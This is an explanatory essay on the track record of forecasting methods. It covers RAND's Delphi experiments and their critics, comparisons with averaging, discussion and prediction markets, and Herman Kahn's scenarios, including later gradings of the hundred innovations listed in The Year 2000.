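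The average interquartile range in the CIA exercise fell from 39 in the first round to 31 in the second and 29 in the third. The third figure isn't comparable with the first two, because the third round repeated only 5 of the 16 groups of questions and asked panellists to assume particular outcomes of the arms-control talks. The assumed outcome strongly affected the answers. If the talks produced a full agreement on offensive and defensive weapons, 78 per cent of respondents ranked intelligence, warning and control as the top Soviet mission, and their answers were more spread out. The organisers concluded that future studies should state such assumptions explicitly.

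In May 1972, nine months after the report, the two governments signed a treaty that limited missile defences to two sites each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, so the treaty doesn't show that the panel had misjudged Soviet leaders' priorities, which are hard to observe even in hindsight. The panellists all worked for one agency and presumably had much of the same intelligence, which weakens their agreement as evidence.

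Japan's government has run a national Delphi survey of future science and technology roughly every five years since 1971, with far larger panels than RAND used. Repeating the survey gives the organisers a reason to review old topics, which they class as realised, partly realised or unrealised. The success rate depends heavily on whether partly realised topics count as successes. Likewise, among the 19 events from RAND's 1964 forecast, counting the arguable cases as successes would raise the score from 5 to 9, or from 26 to 47 per cent.

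### Asking the forecasters again

In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling (1977) asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions in light of what had happened since, and to judge how well the method had worked. The forecasts were over-optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

This agrees with the direction of most errors in the 1964 study, where technologies came late or not at all. It is weaker evidence than an outside scoring, because people were judging their own work, and those who felt let down may have marked it harshly. Eight years is also a short time to test a long-range forecast. But contributors who had reasons to defend their predictions admitted they had been too hopeful, and Kreling concluded that the results cast considerable doubt on the value of the original study.

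## Laboratory tests of whether Delphi makes groups more accurate

Kreling's disillusioned contributors could tell that their forecasts had gone wrong, but not whether the same people would have done better with another method. Testing that requires a comparison group and questions whose answers can be looked up. Dalkey began a series of such experiments at RAND in 1968, and psychologists and management researchers ran others over the following decades. On balance, Delphi was slightly more accurate than a plain average of independent answers. It is much less clear how much of that advantage comes from the feedback, and whether it carries over to forecasts.

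### Guessing figures from an almanac

RAND paid students, most of them from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to estimate figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965 or the number of women marines at the end of the Second World War. Dalkey wanted questions the students could not answer from memory but knew something about, because he thought experts were in much the same position on matters of opinion. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people took part in ten or eleven experiments (Dalkey gives both numbers), usually answering twenty questions in each. They could not look anything up. Between rounds, they normally saw only their own group's median and quartiles.

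Individual students guessed poorly. Over twenty questions, the least accurate were off by a factor of about eight on average, and the most accurate by about 1.6. Some of this difference was luck. When Dalkey randomly assigned the same answers to imaginary students, their scores covered a fairly similar range, though with fewer very bad ones. An organiser who chose the top scorers for the next panel would have been selecting for luck as well as ability.

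Two experiments compared questionnaires with discussion. In one, ten graduate students working at RAND for the summer formed two groups of five, and each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by anonymous questionnaire. In the discussions, which were more orderly than most committee meetings, the students chose a leader at random, listed all the relevant facts they knew, estimated the answer in several ways and then tried to agree. The questionnaire group's median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on 7. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, and Dalkey accepted that the result was not significant by itself.

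In the other experiment, 23 people answered twenty questions, saw the medians and quartiles, answered again, and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three before answering a third time. After the feedback, the overall median was closer to the truth on 8 questions and further from it on 4. After the discussion, it improved on 9 and got worse on 8, a net gain of only one question.

Dalkey also cited a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indices, and less accurate on 2, than groups that could use any method they liked. Campbell then asked all the groups to discuss some of the indices face to face. Discussion made the Delphi groups' answers worse in seven cases out of nine, but improved the other groups' answers in six out of nine. The number of cases is tiny, and the results don't show that discussion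 is always harmful.

The main comparison, between the first and second rounds of Delphi, covered 220 questions. The median got closer to the truth on 89, further away on 51, and did not move on 80, so 64 per cent of the changes were improvements. Each of the eleven groups improved on at least as many questions as it got worse on, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. However, Dalkey described the improvement as small and much less dramatic than the narrowing of the answers. When a group's first answer was already very accurate, a change was more likely to make it worse than better.

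Dalkey tested whether rethinking alone made people more accurate by having two groups answer their questions again without feedback. The median of the group that answered a day later improved on 9 questions and got worse on 9. The median of the group that answered half an hour later improved on 4 and got worse on 7. Both groups then saw feedback and answered once more. The first group's median improved on 6 questions and got worse on 6, while the second's improved on 9 and got worse on 5. Dalkey wrote that both groups showed definite improvement, but only the second group's results support this. With only twenty questions each, these tests are too small to settle how much feedback adds to rethinking.

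### Why an average beats most guesses

Much of the accuracy of a Delphi panel comes from averaging, which needs no feedback. Suppose *n* people give the answers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the mean of their answers is *m*, and the truth is *T*. Each person's error has two parts, the distance from that person's answer to the mean and the distance from the mean to the truth:

*x*ᵢ − *T* = (*x*ᵢ − *m*) + (*m* − *T*)

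Now square both sides and average over the whole group. The squared right-hand side includes the term 2(*x*ᵢ − *m*)(*m* − *T*). This averages to zero, because the distances above a mean always cancel the distances below it. That leaves:

average of (*x*ᵢ − *T*)² = average of (*x*ᵢ − *m*)² + (*m* − *T*)²

The first term on the right is the variance of the answers, a measure of how widely they spread. Rearranging gives the formula:

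(*m* − *T*)² = average of (*x*ᵢ − *T*)² − variance

The squared error of the group's mean equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Variance is never negative, so by this measure the mean is at least as accurate as the members are on average. Dalkey made a similar point about unsquared errors. When he drew groups of different sizes at random from his students' answers, larger groups had smaller errors, and the improvement continued up to 29 members, the largest size he tried. Two large groups of equal size were also more likely to give similar answers than two small ones.

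Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. J. Scott Armstrong (1986), in *Research on Forecasting*, described asking 20 business students how thick a piece of paper would be if somebody folded it in half 40 times. Thirteen guessed less than a foot, five guessed between a foot and a mile, and the other two guessed no more than 2,000 miles. A sheet a tenth of a millimetre thick would reach nearly 70,000 miles. All twenty guesses were too low, so no average could be right. A second round that told the students the median, which was under a foot, would probably have pulled the two best guesses down.

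### How convergence can make a group less accurate

When a panel converges, its members' errors may shrink, but so does the variance of their answers. By the formula, the group's mean gets better only if the average squared error falls by more than the variance. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people answer 60, 90 and 150, so their mean is right. If the two outer people then see that the median is 90 and each move halfway towards it, the mean falls to 95.

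| | Answers | Mean | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 60, 90, 150 | 100 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0 |
| After feedback | 75, 90, 120 | 95 | 375 | 350 | 25 |

Two members are now much closer to the truth, and the third is no worse. But the group's mean has fallen from 100 to 95, because the two large errors used to cancel and no longer do. The range of estimates is half as wide, so an observer might well conclude that the panel had learned something.

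The median is 90 in both rounds, so a Delphi report that used the median would have been off by 10 each time. Dalkey pointed out that people who only move towards the median cannot change it. It changes only if someone crosses it, so convergence alone cannot make the median more or less accurate.

To explain why his groups usually improved, Dalkey divided each one into people who kept their first answers and people who changed them. Those who changed generally moved towards the middle of the group, which brought the group's mean closer to the answers of those who had not changed. Feedback therefore makes the group more accurate when the mean of those who kept their answers is closer to the truth than the mean of the whole group.

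In the example, the person who kept the answer of 90 was off by only 10, while the other two were off by 40 and 50. But the average of those two was 105, which was off by only 5, so the group became less accurate when they moved towards 90. If the truth had been 85, their average would have been off by 20 and the answer of 90 by only 5, and the same movement would have reduced the error of the group's mean from 15 to 10. Whether the movement helps depends on the average of each subgroup, and so on whether its members' errors cancel.

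Dalkey's students mostly met this condition. Those whose first answers were near the median tended to keep them, and on average they were more accurate than the rest. But part of the improvement remained unexplained. On 94 questions, the whole group was more accurate in the first round than the people who would keep their answers. In the second round, this was true of 125 questions. Convergence alone should not have raised that number. Dalkey thought the feedback had brought out knowledge that people had not used in their first answers, but he could not say how.

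Eisbernd noted that panellists in RAND's experiments moved more strongly towards the median than towards the truth. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) describes three studies in which researchers gave panellists invented first-round results, and the average second-round answer moved towards the invented figures. This suggests that panellists respond partly to the reported figure itself, even when it is false.

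In Dalkey's experiments, a narrow range of answers was weaker evidence of accuracy after feedback. In the first round, groups with more scattered answers had larger errors, so disagreement was a useful warning. After feedback, the error for a given amount of disagreement was larger than in the first round. Dalkey concluded that there had been "too much convergence", and suggested telling each person only where their answer ranked in the group, so that they would have a reason to reconsider but no median to aim at.

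### What people knew about their own knowledge

Another way to improve a panel might be to rely on the members who say they know most. Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg's *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts* (1964) reports an earlier RAND experiment that tried this by using panellists' ratings of their own competence to compute the consensus. In several of the later experiments, Dalkey asked students to rate their confidence or competence on each question, generally from 1 to 5. Students who rated themselves highly were never more accurate as a subgroup than the whole group. The correlation between self-rating and accuracy varied from 0.07 in one group to 0.65 in another.

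But the average rating that a group gave to a question did predict how well the group would answer it. Separate groups also largely agreed about which questions they could answer, with an average correlation of 0.81. Combining the ratings with the amount of disagreement within the group predicted accuracy better still. On the 15 first-round questions where a group rated itself 3 or higher and its answers were close together, its median was typically off by about 15 per cent. On 22 questions with slightly lower ratings and widely scattered answers, the median was typically off by a factor of about three.

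Dalkey thought the importance of this result could "hardly be overemphasized", because it might let organisers attach an accuracy score to each answer. For a forecaster, such scores would be more useful than a slightly better median. Organisers would still need to check the scores against known outcomes in the same field, since students may judge their own knowledge of telephones better than experts judge their own knowledge of the next thirty years.

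Later researchers disagreed about whether self-ratings identify the better panellists. Rowe and Wright (2001), reviewing the evidence in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, found a few studies in which self-ratings did so and more in which they did not. They recommended weighting all panellists equally, partly because organisers seldom have the record of past forecasts needed to work out better weights.

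### Sackman's critique and the replies

RAND published Dalkey's results in 1969. Five years later it published a report in which Sackman told companies and governments to stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established that it was scientifically sound. He had looked at about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method against the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires. Those standards require test-makers to show that the questions cover the subject properly, report how precise the results are, and compare predictions with outcomes. Sackman found that Delphi studies seldom did any of this.

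He also argued that the usual statistical tests are hard to apply after the first round, because the answers are no longer independent. In *Delphi Critique*, the 1975 book version of his report, he illustrated "specious consensus" with the autokinetic effect. People who watch a still point of light in a dark room see it move. When they estimate the distance aloud in a group, their estimates gradually converge, although the true distance is zero.

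Sackman doubted the value of experts too. He cited a study by Zarnowitz of eight sets of expert forecasts of US gross national product from 1953 to 1963. The experts were off by $10 billion on average, while assuming that the previous year's increase would repeat gave an average error of $12 billion. Sackman called the two errors effectively the same, but the experts' error was a sixth smaller, and the study covered ordinary economic forecasts, not Delphi panels.

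He acknowledged that he had suggested, but not proven, that most Delphi results were invalid, and he had not compared Delphi with other forecasting methods. He wanted users to switch to rigorous questionnaires, but he had no evidence that these would forecast any better, and people still had to make the decisions they had been using Delphi for.

According to OBrien, Helmer called Sackman's report a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception. Helmer rejected Sackman's case completely, but he admitted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified and proposed further research. Twiss, another commentator, said that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but that nobody could dismiss them entirely, because RAND had published them. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted a whole issue to responses in 1975.

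Some of Sackman's standards fit Delphi badly. Opinion pollsters need a representative sample because they want to learn what a population thinks, but a Delphi panel is meant to find the right answer and may do so without representing anyone. Sackman was right that feedback ends independence, but in Dalkey's experiments the median improved more often than not after feedback, so losing independence need not make the answer worse. Sackman's criticism is much stronger when applied to long-range forecasts, such as Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study, which was one of his examples. The organisers of those forecasts had published medians and quartiles without any comparable test.

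By 1978, O'Brien had concluded that Delphi was still unproven after a quarter century of use. Studies comparing Delphi with other procedures did not consistently support Helmer's claim that it was slightly better.

### Delphi compared with averaging, discussion and markets

The best-known later review, Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), was more favourable. They counted the studies that had compared Delphi with averaging independent answers and with ordinary group discussion.

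| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging independent answers | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The 12-to-2 tally makes the evidence look stronger than it is. As Rowe and Wright explained two years later, only five of the twelve favourable studies reported significant gains over the rounds, and two of those five may have been analyses of the same data. In another five, including Dalkey's RAND work, Delphi was better more often than not, or better by a margin that was not statistically significant. In the last two, it was better only under certain conditions. The tally also gives a small gain the same weight as a large one and leaves out unpublished studies.

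Many of the favourable results came from comparing a panel's first round with its last. This is a sensible test because it uses the same people, but it doesn't show whether the feedback or another chance to think improved their answers.

One of the two unfavourable studies, by Gustafson and colleagues, found that the final Delphi answers were less accurate than the first-round answers on seven of eight questions. O'Brien noted that participants received written feedback in one another's presence, so the study was not a clean test of the usual method. The other study, by Boje and Murnighan, found that accuracy fell over the rounds on three of four questions.

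Fred Woudenberg reviewed much of the same literature in 1991 and came to a harsher conclusion. He found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of using judgement, and he attributed its consensus mainly to pressure to conform, which panellists felt when they saw the group statistics. Dalkey's own data, which show estimates moving toward the median, agree with this account of consensus. Woudenberg's conclusion about accuracy is harder to reconcile with Rowe and Wright's count, but the two differ less if most of the gains they counted are small.

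Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. The most similar is the nominal group technique, in which people write down estimates, discuss them face to face and make their final estimates privately. Of the comparisons Rowe and Wright listed, two favoured the nominal group technique, three found no notable difference and one favoured Delphi. They preferred Delphi mainly because it is cheaper and does not require everyone to meet.

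Few experiments have compared Delphi with prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out according to the answer and the price serves as the group's estimate. In 2011 Andreas Graefe and Armstrong published an experiment in which 227 people answered ten factual questions by discussion, nominal group, Delphi or market. They found no significant overall difference in accuracy. Delphi was more accurate than discussion on two questions, while the markets were less accurate than discussion on three and more accurate on none. Delphi was also more accurate than a simple average of independent estimates, but the markets improved little on the average. However, the participants had no special information to trade on, and using such information is supposed to be a market's main strength.

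### Which part of Delphi does the work

Averaging has the strongest support, and any panel gets its benefit in the first round. The evidence for feedback is weaker and partly contradictory. In Dalkey's tests, the groups that answered again without feedback did not improve, but one of the two made no net gain with feedback either. Boje and Murnighan, and later Parenté and colleagues, compared feedback with simply answering again and found the feedback either unnecessary or harmful.

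The kind of feedback may explain some of this. Dalkey found that circulating the reasons behind outlying answers, the usual practice, produced no more accuracy than circulating the statistics alone. But when Rowe and Wright (1996) gave groups reasons without averages, averages without reasons, or no feedback, the groups that received reasons improved most. People in those groups changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. People who saw only averages made larger changes that generally did not bring them closer to it.

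The two results may conflict because of differences in what the participants could tell each other. A student guessing the number of telephones in Africa has few reasons worth sharing, and Dalkey thought there would soon be little to gain from "piling opinion on opinion". He never tested feedback that contained new facts. Rowe and Wright recommended sending panellists the average and everyone's reasons, including those of people near the middle, because people may give similar forecasts for different reasons. Most laboratory studies have circulated only means or medians, without new facts or reasons, so they tested a simpler method than the one Helmer had described.

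Extra rounds matter less. Dalkey reported in 1968 that most convergence happens between the first and second rounds. When he compared Delphi with discussion, the questionnaire answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse. Other researchers found improvement up to the third or fourth round, and Rowe and Wright suggested that three rounds are generally enough.

Anonymity is the hardest part of Delphi to isolate. O'Brien listed 19 studies that compared signed and unsigned questionnaires, and 13 of them found no difference in the answers. But Delphi was made anonymous because a junior engineer might not contradict a general in a meeting, and those studies don't show whether he would.

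### Students, experts and the future

Dalkey was careful about applying his results to expert panels. The students were most accurate when given about 30 seconds per question, but he warned that this was no guide to how long people should spend estimating the date of a new technology. He mentioned other experiments, with predictions of economic and technological events, that seemed to show the same patterns of convergence and accuracy, but he wanted better-controlled tests to confirm them.

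One argument for using students is that experts often give much the same answers as everyone else. O'Brien described a study by Bedford in which 26 specialists and 25 housewives gave very similar forecasts about communication services in the home. Welty put the questions that Rescher had asked 58 senior scientists and science administrators to 192 engineering students, and found no difference in their judgements. But neither study checked whether the answers were right. Two groups can agree because the experts know little more than the public, or because both have read the same predictions in the newspapers. Armstrong's review offers better evidence because it concerns accuracy. He found that expertise beyond a minimal level is of little value in forecasting change, though it does help people judge the current situation.

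Knowledge seems to affect how people use feedback. In one study that Rowe and Wright described, Jolson and Rossow questioned separate panels of computer company staff and naval personnel. Over the rounds, each panel became more accurate on questions in its own field and less accurate on questions outside it. Riggs asked students to forecast the points difference in college football games, and Delphi helped more with the game they knew more about. Experiments with uninformed students may therefore underestimate how much Delphi helps a panel that knows its subject.

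The difference between facts and forecasts, however, suggests that Delphi may be less accurate in forecasting than in tests on factual questions. When students estimated in 1968 how many telephones Africa had in 1965, the answer already existed, and each student had a few clues to it, with errors that could partly cancel. The date of fusion power depended on discoveries and budgets that did not yet exist, and specialists can all be wrong in the same direction, as RAND's 1964 space panel was. In Brockhoff's experiments, Delphi groups were more accurate than discussion groups on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts, although Rowe and Wright noted that the forecasts may simply have been harder. Parenté and colleagues found that further rounds improved the accuracy of predictions of when an event would happen, but not of whether it would happen.

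## Herman Kahn's scenarios and the record of The Year 2000

Dalkey and Helmer used experts' numerical estimates to fill gaps in the data. Their RAND colleague Herman Kahn came to distrust calculation on the questions he cared about most, and wrote narrative scenarios instead. He insisted that the scenarios were not predictions. But *The Year 2000*, which he published in 1967 with his Hudson Institute colleague Anthony Wiener, also lists a hundred technical innovations to expect by the end of the century, and other people have since graded the list for accuracy.

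### From simulations to stories

According to *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), Kahn joined RAND in 1947, aged 25, and worked out ballistics by hand before becoming an expert in Monte Carlo methods, which estimate probabilities by random trials. Kahn explained these methods with a game of solitaire. Counting every shuffle that leads to a win would take more than a lifetime, even with a fast computer, but anyone can estimate the chance of winning by playing a thousand games and counting the wins. Analysts could study a bombing raid in the same way if they knew the odds at each stage.

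In a 1957 RAND survey, Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann separated statistical uncertainty, which comes from random variation, from what they called real uncertainty, which comes from people's differing assumptions and objectives. How many bombers will break down is a statistical question, but no number of simulated raids will reveal how much a government values the lives of its own civilians compared with those of neutrals or enemies. Kahn and Mann worried most about "modelism", an analyst's attachment to an idealised model at the expense of the real problem. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn mocked researchers who boasted of ten million multiplications and asked whether anyone wanted to argue with an electronic machine, and he answered yes.

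This explains why a simulation may mislead, but not why a story would do better. A storyteller also has to choose assumptions, and can choose the ending too. Kahn hoped that writing out the events would expose the assumptions so that other people could challenge them. He continued this work at the Hudson Institute, which began selling its studies of the future to companies in 1964.

### Where the word came from

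The word "scenario" comes from Italian, and in English it meant the outline of a play or opera, and later a film script. A popular account says that Leo Rosten, a humorist and screenwriter who worked with RAND, suggested it to analysts who needed a name for their descriptions of future wars. That account comes from histories written decades later, and there is less evidence for it from the time.

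Fosbrook dates RAND's first scenarios to the late 1950s, when RAND was also running war games for the Defense Department. The briefing that players received at the start of a war game was traditionally called the "general situation". According to the operations analysis site opanalytics.ca, McHugh noticed in a 1966 report on war games at the US Naval War College that people were starting to use "scenario" as well, or instead. Time's *The Futurists* (1966) put "scenario writing" in quotation marks and counted it among methods that seemed "fairly arcane", so the word was evidently still new outside RAND's circle. RAND claims some credit for bringing it into defence planning. The dates are consistent with that claim, but they don't show that Kahn himself chose the word.

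The meaning of "scenario" changed. In a war game, the general situation described the players' starting position and their decisions determined what happened next, whereas Kahn wrote both the starting position and the events that followed.

### Kahn's reasons for writing scenarios

In *The Use of Scenarios*, a chapter of the 1967 book, Kahn and Wiener required only that a scenario's events "could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". A scenario could describe how a crisis grew into a war, how the war was fought or ended, the peace that followed, or the development of a whole nation.

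Kahn and Wiener wanted scenarios above all to break the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the present. They called this "carry-over" thinking and believed that it persisted even in people who knew better. Writing a scenario also forces the author to settle details. In an abstract analysis, no particular set of details seems worth examining, so the analyst examines none, although working through a few arbitrary cases might be very helpful. A scenario can also show politics, economics, military force and a leader's personality affecting one another at the same time, which a list of separate forecasts cannot. Kahn and Wiener suggested replaying real crises, such as Suez or Berlin, with different outcomes.

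They also thought that scenarios could serve as artificial case histories where real ones were scarce, which is harder to accept. A historian studying the Suez crisis may find something that contradicts their beliefs, whereas an invented crisis contains only what its author put in. It can show that a sequence of events is conceivable, or that a planner's beliefs contradict one another, but it is not evidence of how governments behave.

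Some critics of scenarios said that only a paranoid person could dream up so many plots, provocations and attacks. Kahn and Wiener replied that planners are responsible for considering how things can go wrong, and that the real world supplies plenty of examples. They said a particular scenario might contain paranoid ideas, but readers should judge this by how plausible the scenario is. They added that an author may reasonably include a somewhat paranoid decision-maker, since such people do come to power.

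Other critics said that scenarios could be so unrealistic that they were useless, or even dangerously misleading. Kahn and Wiener answered that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device". They argued that since nobody knows the future, critics cannot be certain that a scenario is unrealistic. They added that critics should attack the particular scenario, not the method, and that even an unrealistic scenario may start a useful discussion.

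These two replies fit together badly. Kahn and Wiener answered the charge of paranoia by telling readers to judge a scenario by its plausibility. They answered the charge of unreality by saying that the future is too uncertain for critics to rule a story out, and warned that history will probably produce events that most observers would find implausible even in retrospect. If plausibility is such a poor guide, it cannot do much to separate a paranoid scenario from a prudent one. Experiments also suggest that adding detail makes a story seem more likely than it is.

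### A war scenario step by step

*On Thermonuclear War* is a 668-page argument that nuclear war was possible and that a country could survive it. In the later *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn described how such a war might start, using a ladder of 44 rungs from an "ostensible crisis" to all-out "spasm" war, with many points at which either side might stop. He and Wiener wrote that a scenario should show how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each party could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

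One of the most notorious passages in *On Thermonuclear War* concerns food after a nuclear war. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* describes his plan to label food by how radioactive it was and give contaminated food to the elderly. The table sets out the reasoning behind the plan step by step. The right-hand column applies Kahn's second question to each step, with illustrative alternatives that are not his own.

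| Step | What happens | How it might go differently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear explosions spread radioactive strontium-90 over farmland | The attacker explodes its bombs high in the air, which causes much less local fallout |
| 2 | Crops and milk absorb the strontium, which collects in people's bones because it behaves like calcium | Farmers treat the soil or switch to crops that absorb less |
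| 3 | Officials find that much of the food exceeds peacetime safety limits | They enforce the limits anyway, and people starve |
| 4 | They relax the limits and sort food into five grades | They have too few instruments, or nobody trusts the labels |
| 5 | Children and pregnant women get the cleanest food, people over 40 or 50 get the fourth grade, and animals get the worst | Whoever has money or weapons takes the clean food |

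Step 5 depends on the delay between eating strontium-90 and developing cancer, which is often decades. A 60-year-old who eats contaminated food will probably die of something else first, but a child may live long enough to become ill. If there isn't enough clean food for everyone, giving older people the most contaminated of the food set aside for humans will therefore prevent some cancers. Many readers found this repellent, but it follows from the earlier steps.

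Step 4 is the weak part, because sorting a country's food requires laboratories, transport, records and officials whom people obey, and a large nuclear attack might destroy all of these. A reader arguing about whether it is right to feed contaminated food to the old may not notice the assumption that a working government survived. Kahn and Wiener admitted that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they do not focus on.

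The exercise could still be useful. A government that had never thought about step 4 would have no reason to buy radiation meters in advance. Kahn claimed this sort of benefit, which doesn't depend on the war taking place or following the story.

### The surprise-free world

By the mid-1960s Kahn was applying the same approach to the whole world. He and Wiener previewed their book's method in an article for *Toward the Year 2000*, a 1967 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. They began with a "multifold trend" of thirteen long-running changes that they expected to continue for at least another 33 years. These included the accumulation of scientific knowledge, rising affluence, the growth of cities, the spread of literacy and an increasing capability for mass destruction. They then divided the century into 33-year periods to see how such trends had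 combined in the past, and projected statistics such as population and gross national product (GNP).

Kahn and Wiener continued the trends and current expectations to produce a "surprise-free" projection, one that seemed less surprising than any other specific possibility. The projection allowed for trends to change. Extending past growth would have given a world population of 7.2 billion in 2000, but they expected growth to slow and projected 6.4 billion. They added detail to the projection to make a "Standard World", then described eight "canonical variations" on it. In two of the variations countries cooperate more, in three they turn inward, and in three the world is more violent, though none of them includes a large central war.

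They also listed surprises that the projection left out, including invasions, revolutions, famine, economic depression, new mass movements and economic growth of 10 per cent a year in China. They conceded that a third of a century with no such surprises would be very surprising.

A surprise-free future can be more likely than any other single future and still be unlikely. Suppose there are twenty possible surprises, each independent and with a 10 per cent chance of happening. The chance that none occurs is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. The chance that one particular surprise occurs and the other nineteen don't is only 1.4 per cent, about a ninth as much. The surprise-free future may be a good standard of comparison, but a planner who treated it as the expected future would probably be wrong.

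Kahn and Wiener's own history supports the same point. In 1967, they asked what a surprise-free projection would have looked like in 1900 or 1933. One made in 1900 would have missed the First World War, the fall of five dynasties, the Russian Revolution and the Great Depression. They doubted that anyone speculating in either year would have predicted most of what followed.

*The Year 2000* projected population more accurately than US output. Its world population forecast was only 0.3 billion too high, while RAND's 1964 Delphi panel had been about a billion too low. The figures for China (1.3 billion) and India (1 billion) were within about 6 per cent of the actual populations. For US GNP, the book gave a range from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion in 1965 dollars, with a best estimate close to the top. Actual output was a little over three times its 1965 level, or roughly $2,300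 billion, which was within the range but far below the best estimate.

The political forecasts were less accurate. The Standard World of 2000 includes the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, none of which existed by then. From the late 1970s, China's economy grew at close to 10 per cent a year, a rate Kahn and Wiener had classed as a surprise. Two of their eight variations on the Standard World include an "eroded" Communist movement, but that falls far short of the disappearance of the Soviet state. All eight stayed fairly close to the Standard World, so they covered a narrower range than their number suggests.

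### Marking the hundred innovations

The list of a hundred technical innovations is the easiest part of the book to check. Kahn and Wiener included 25 that most people would welcome, such as better weather forecasts, and 25 that were controversial, such as drugs to control mood and personality. They chose the other 50 partly because they were interesting and partly to show how easily anyone could make such a list. Four people had sent them suggestions, but they described no panel, rounds or scenario that produced the items, so the list tests the judgement of Kahn's circle more than scenario writing.

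Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had the list marked by experts from several scientific fields. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, written for a philanthropic foundation, describes the procedure. Eight judges with industrial or academic backgrounds independently gave each item a score from 1 to 5:

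1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that has come true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that has come true.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight scores and counted an item as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. By this test, about 45 per cent of the items were accurate.

The four best-rated items were cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes"; pervasive business use of computers; direct satellite broadcasts to homes; and multiple uses for lasers. The four worst were human hibernation for months or years; human hibernation for hours or days; nuclear explosives for mining and other purposes; and cheap, reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles. A former colleague recalls in the Hudson Institute's *The Centenary of Herman Kahn* that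 Kahn was a keen advocate of missile defence, and this may have made him too hopeful about it.

Averaging the scores produces odd results. If seven judges say "Okay" and one says "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the item fails. If four say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2 and the item passes, even though half the judges think it hasn't happened. Muehlhauser noted that means are technically inappropriate for a ranked scale, but he guessed that another method would not have changed the overall results much.

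Vague wording also made some predictions hard to judge. The judges agreed closely about satellite broadcasts, which either reach homes or don't, but disagreed about items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". One item combines permanent manned satellites, bases on the Moon and interplanetary travel. People were living on space stations by 2000, but there were no Moon bases, so the judges had to decide how to rate a prediction that was only partly right. Even one of the worst-rated predictions, the civil use of nuclear explosions, partly came true as literally worded, because the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred of them between 1965 and 1988, some for excavation. The judges presumably took the prediction to mean an ordinary commercial practice.

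A second scoring gave much the same result. Andy Hines, a futurist who had worked with Albright, went through the hundred items because he thought the score looked low. He found that 49 per cent had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 per cent were close. He already knew Albright's result, so the check was not blind, but he had hoped for a higher figure. By his account, he and his colleagues had scored their own forecasts at about 67 per cent, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78 per cent for his, though forecasters have an obvious reason to score their own work generously.

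### Why the computing forecasts did better

Albright also sorted the items into nine fields. In computers and communication, about 80 per cent of the forecasts were correct. In every other field, the figure was below about 50 per cent.

Many of the computing forecasts have held up well. Kahn and Wiener expected real-time automated credit and banking systems, home computers that communicated with the outside world, and personal pagers, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones". They were less accurate about how people would access computers. They imagined homes and businesses paying for metered time on shared machines, as they did for electricity, and did not foresee that most households would buy their own computer. They also expected computers to help with translation, teaching and medical diagnosis, and to serve "to some degree, as a general intellectual collaborator". A judge in 2002 could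 reasonably have rejected that last prediction, since programs that fit it well only arrived in the 2020s.

Albright's explanation is that computing power was already rising and its cost falling in 1967, and that both trends continued. Cheaper components made more complex applications possible, and lower costs let more people experiment, which led to further improvements. He advised forecasters to look for sustained trends like these.

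The advice is sensible but easier to apply in hindsight. In 1967 aviation had a strong trend too. Airliners had been getting faster for decades, and Kahn and Wiener's list includes giant supersonic jets. Concorde first flew in 1969, but airlines bought very few, and supersonic travel never became common. A forecaster can't tell from a rising curve alone whether the trend will last. Albright's account of the mechanism helps more, because falling costs kept attracting new users to computing, while supersonic flight stayed expensive.

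### How confident were Kahn and Wiener?

A score of 45 per cent would be respectable for forecasts given even odds, but Muehlhauser argued that Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident. They wrote in the book that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood" that it would happen before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." If this means that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to happen by then, they were far too confident.

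Muehlhauser admitted that Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that 90 to 95 of the items each had "a great likelihood" of happening, which might be anything from 65 to 90 per cent. He found it hard to imagine that they expected nearly all of such radical and specific items to come true.

He settled the matter with the book's next list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That range runs from odds of five to one against, a probability of about 17 per cent, to five to one in favour, about 83 per cent. If every item on the main list was more likely than every item on the second, each of the hundred must have had a chance above 83 per cent. The table shows how many items should have come true on each reading.

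| Source of the figure | Items out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener expected 90–95 per cent to come true | 90–95 |
| Each item had a chance above 83 per cent | at least 83 |
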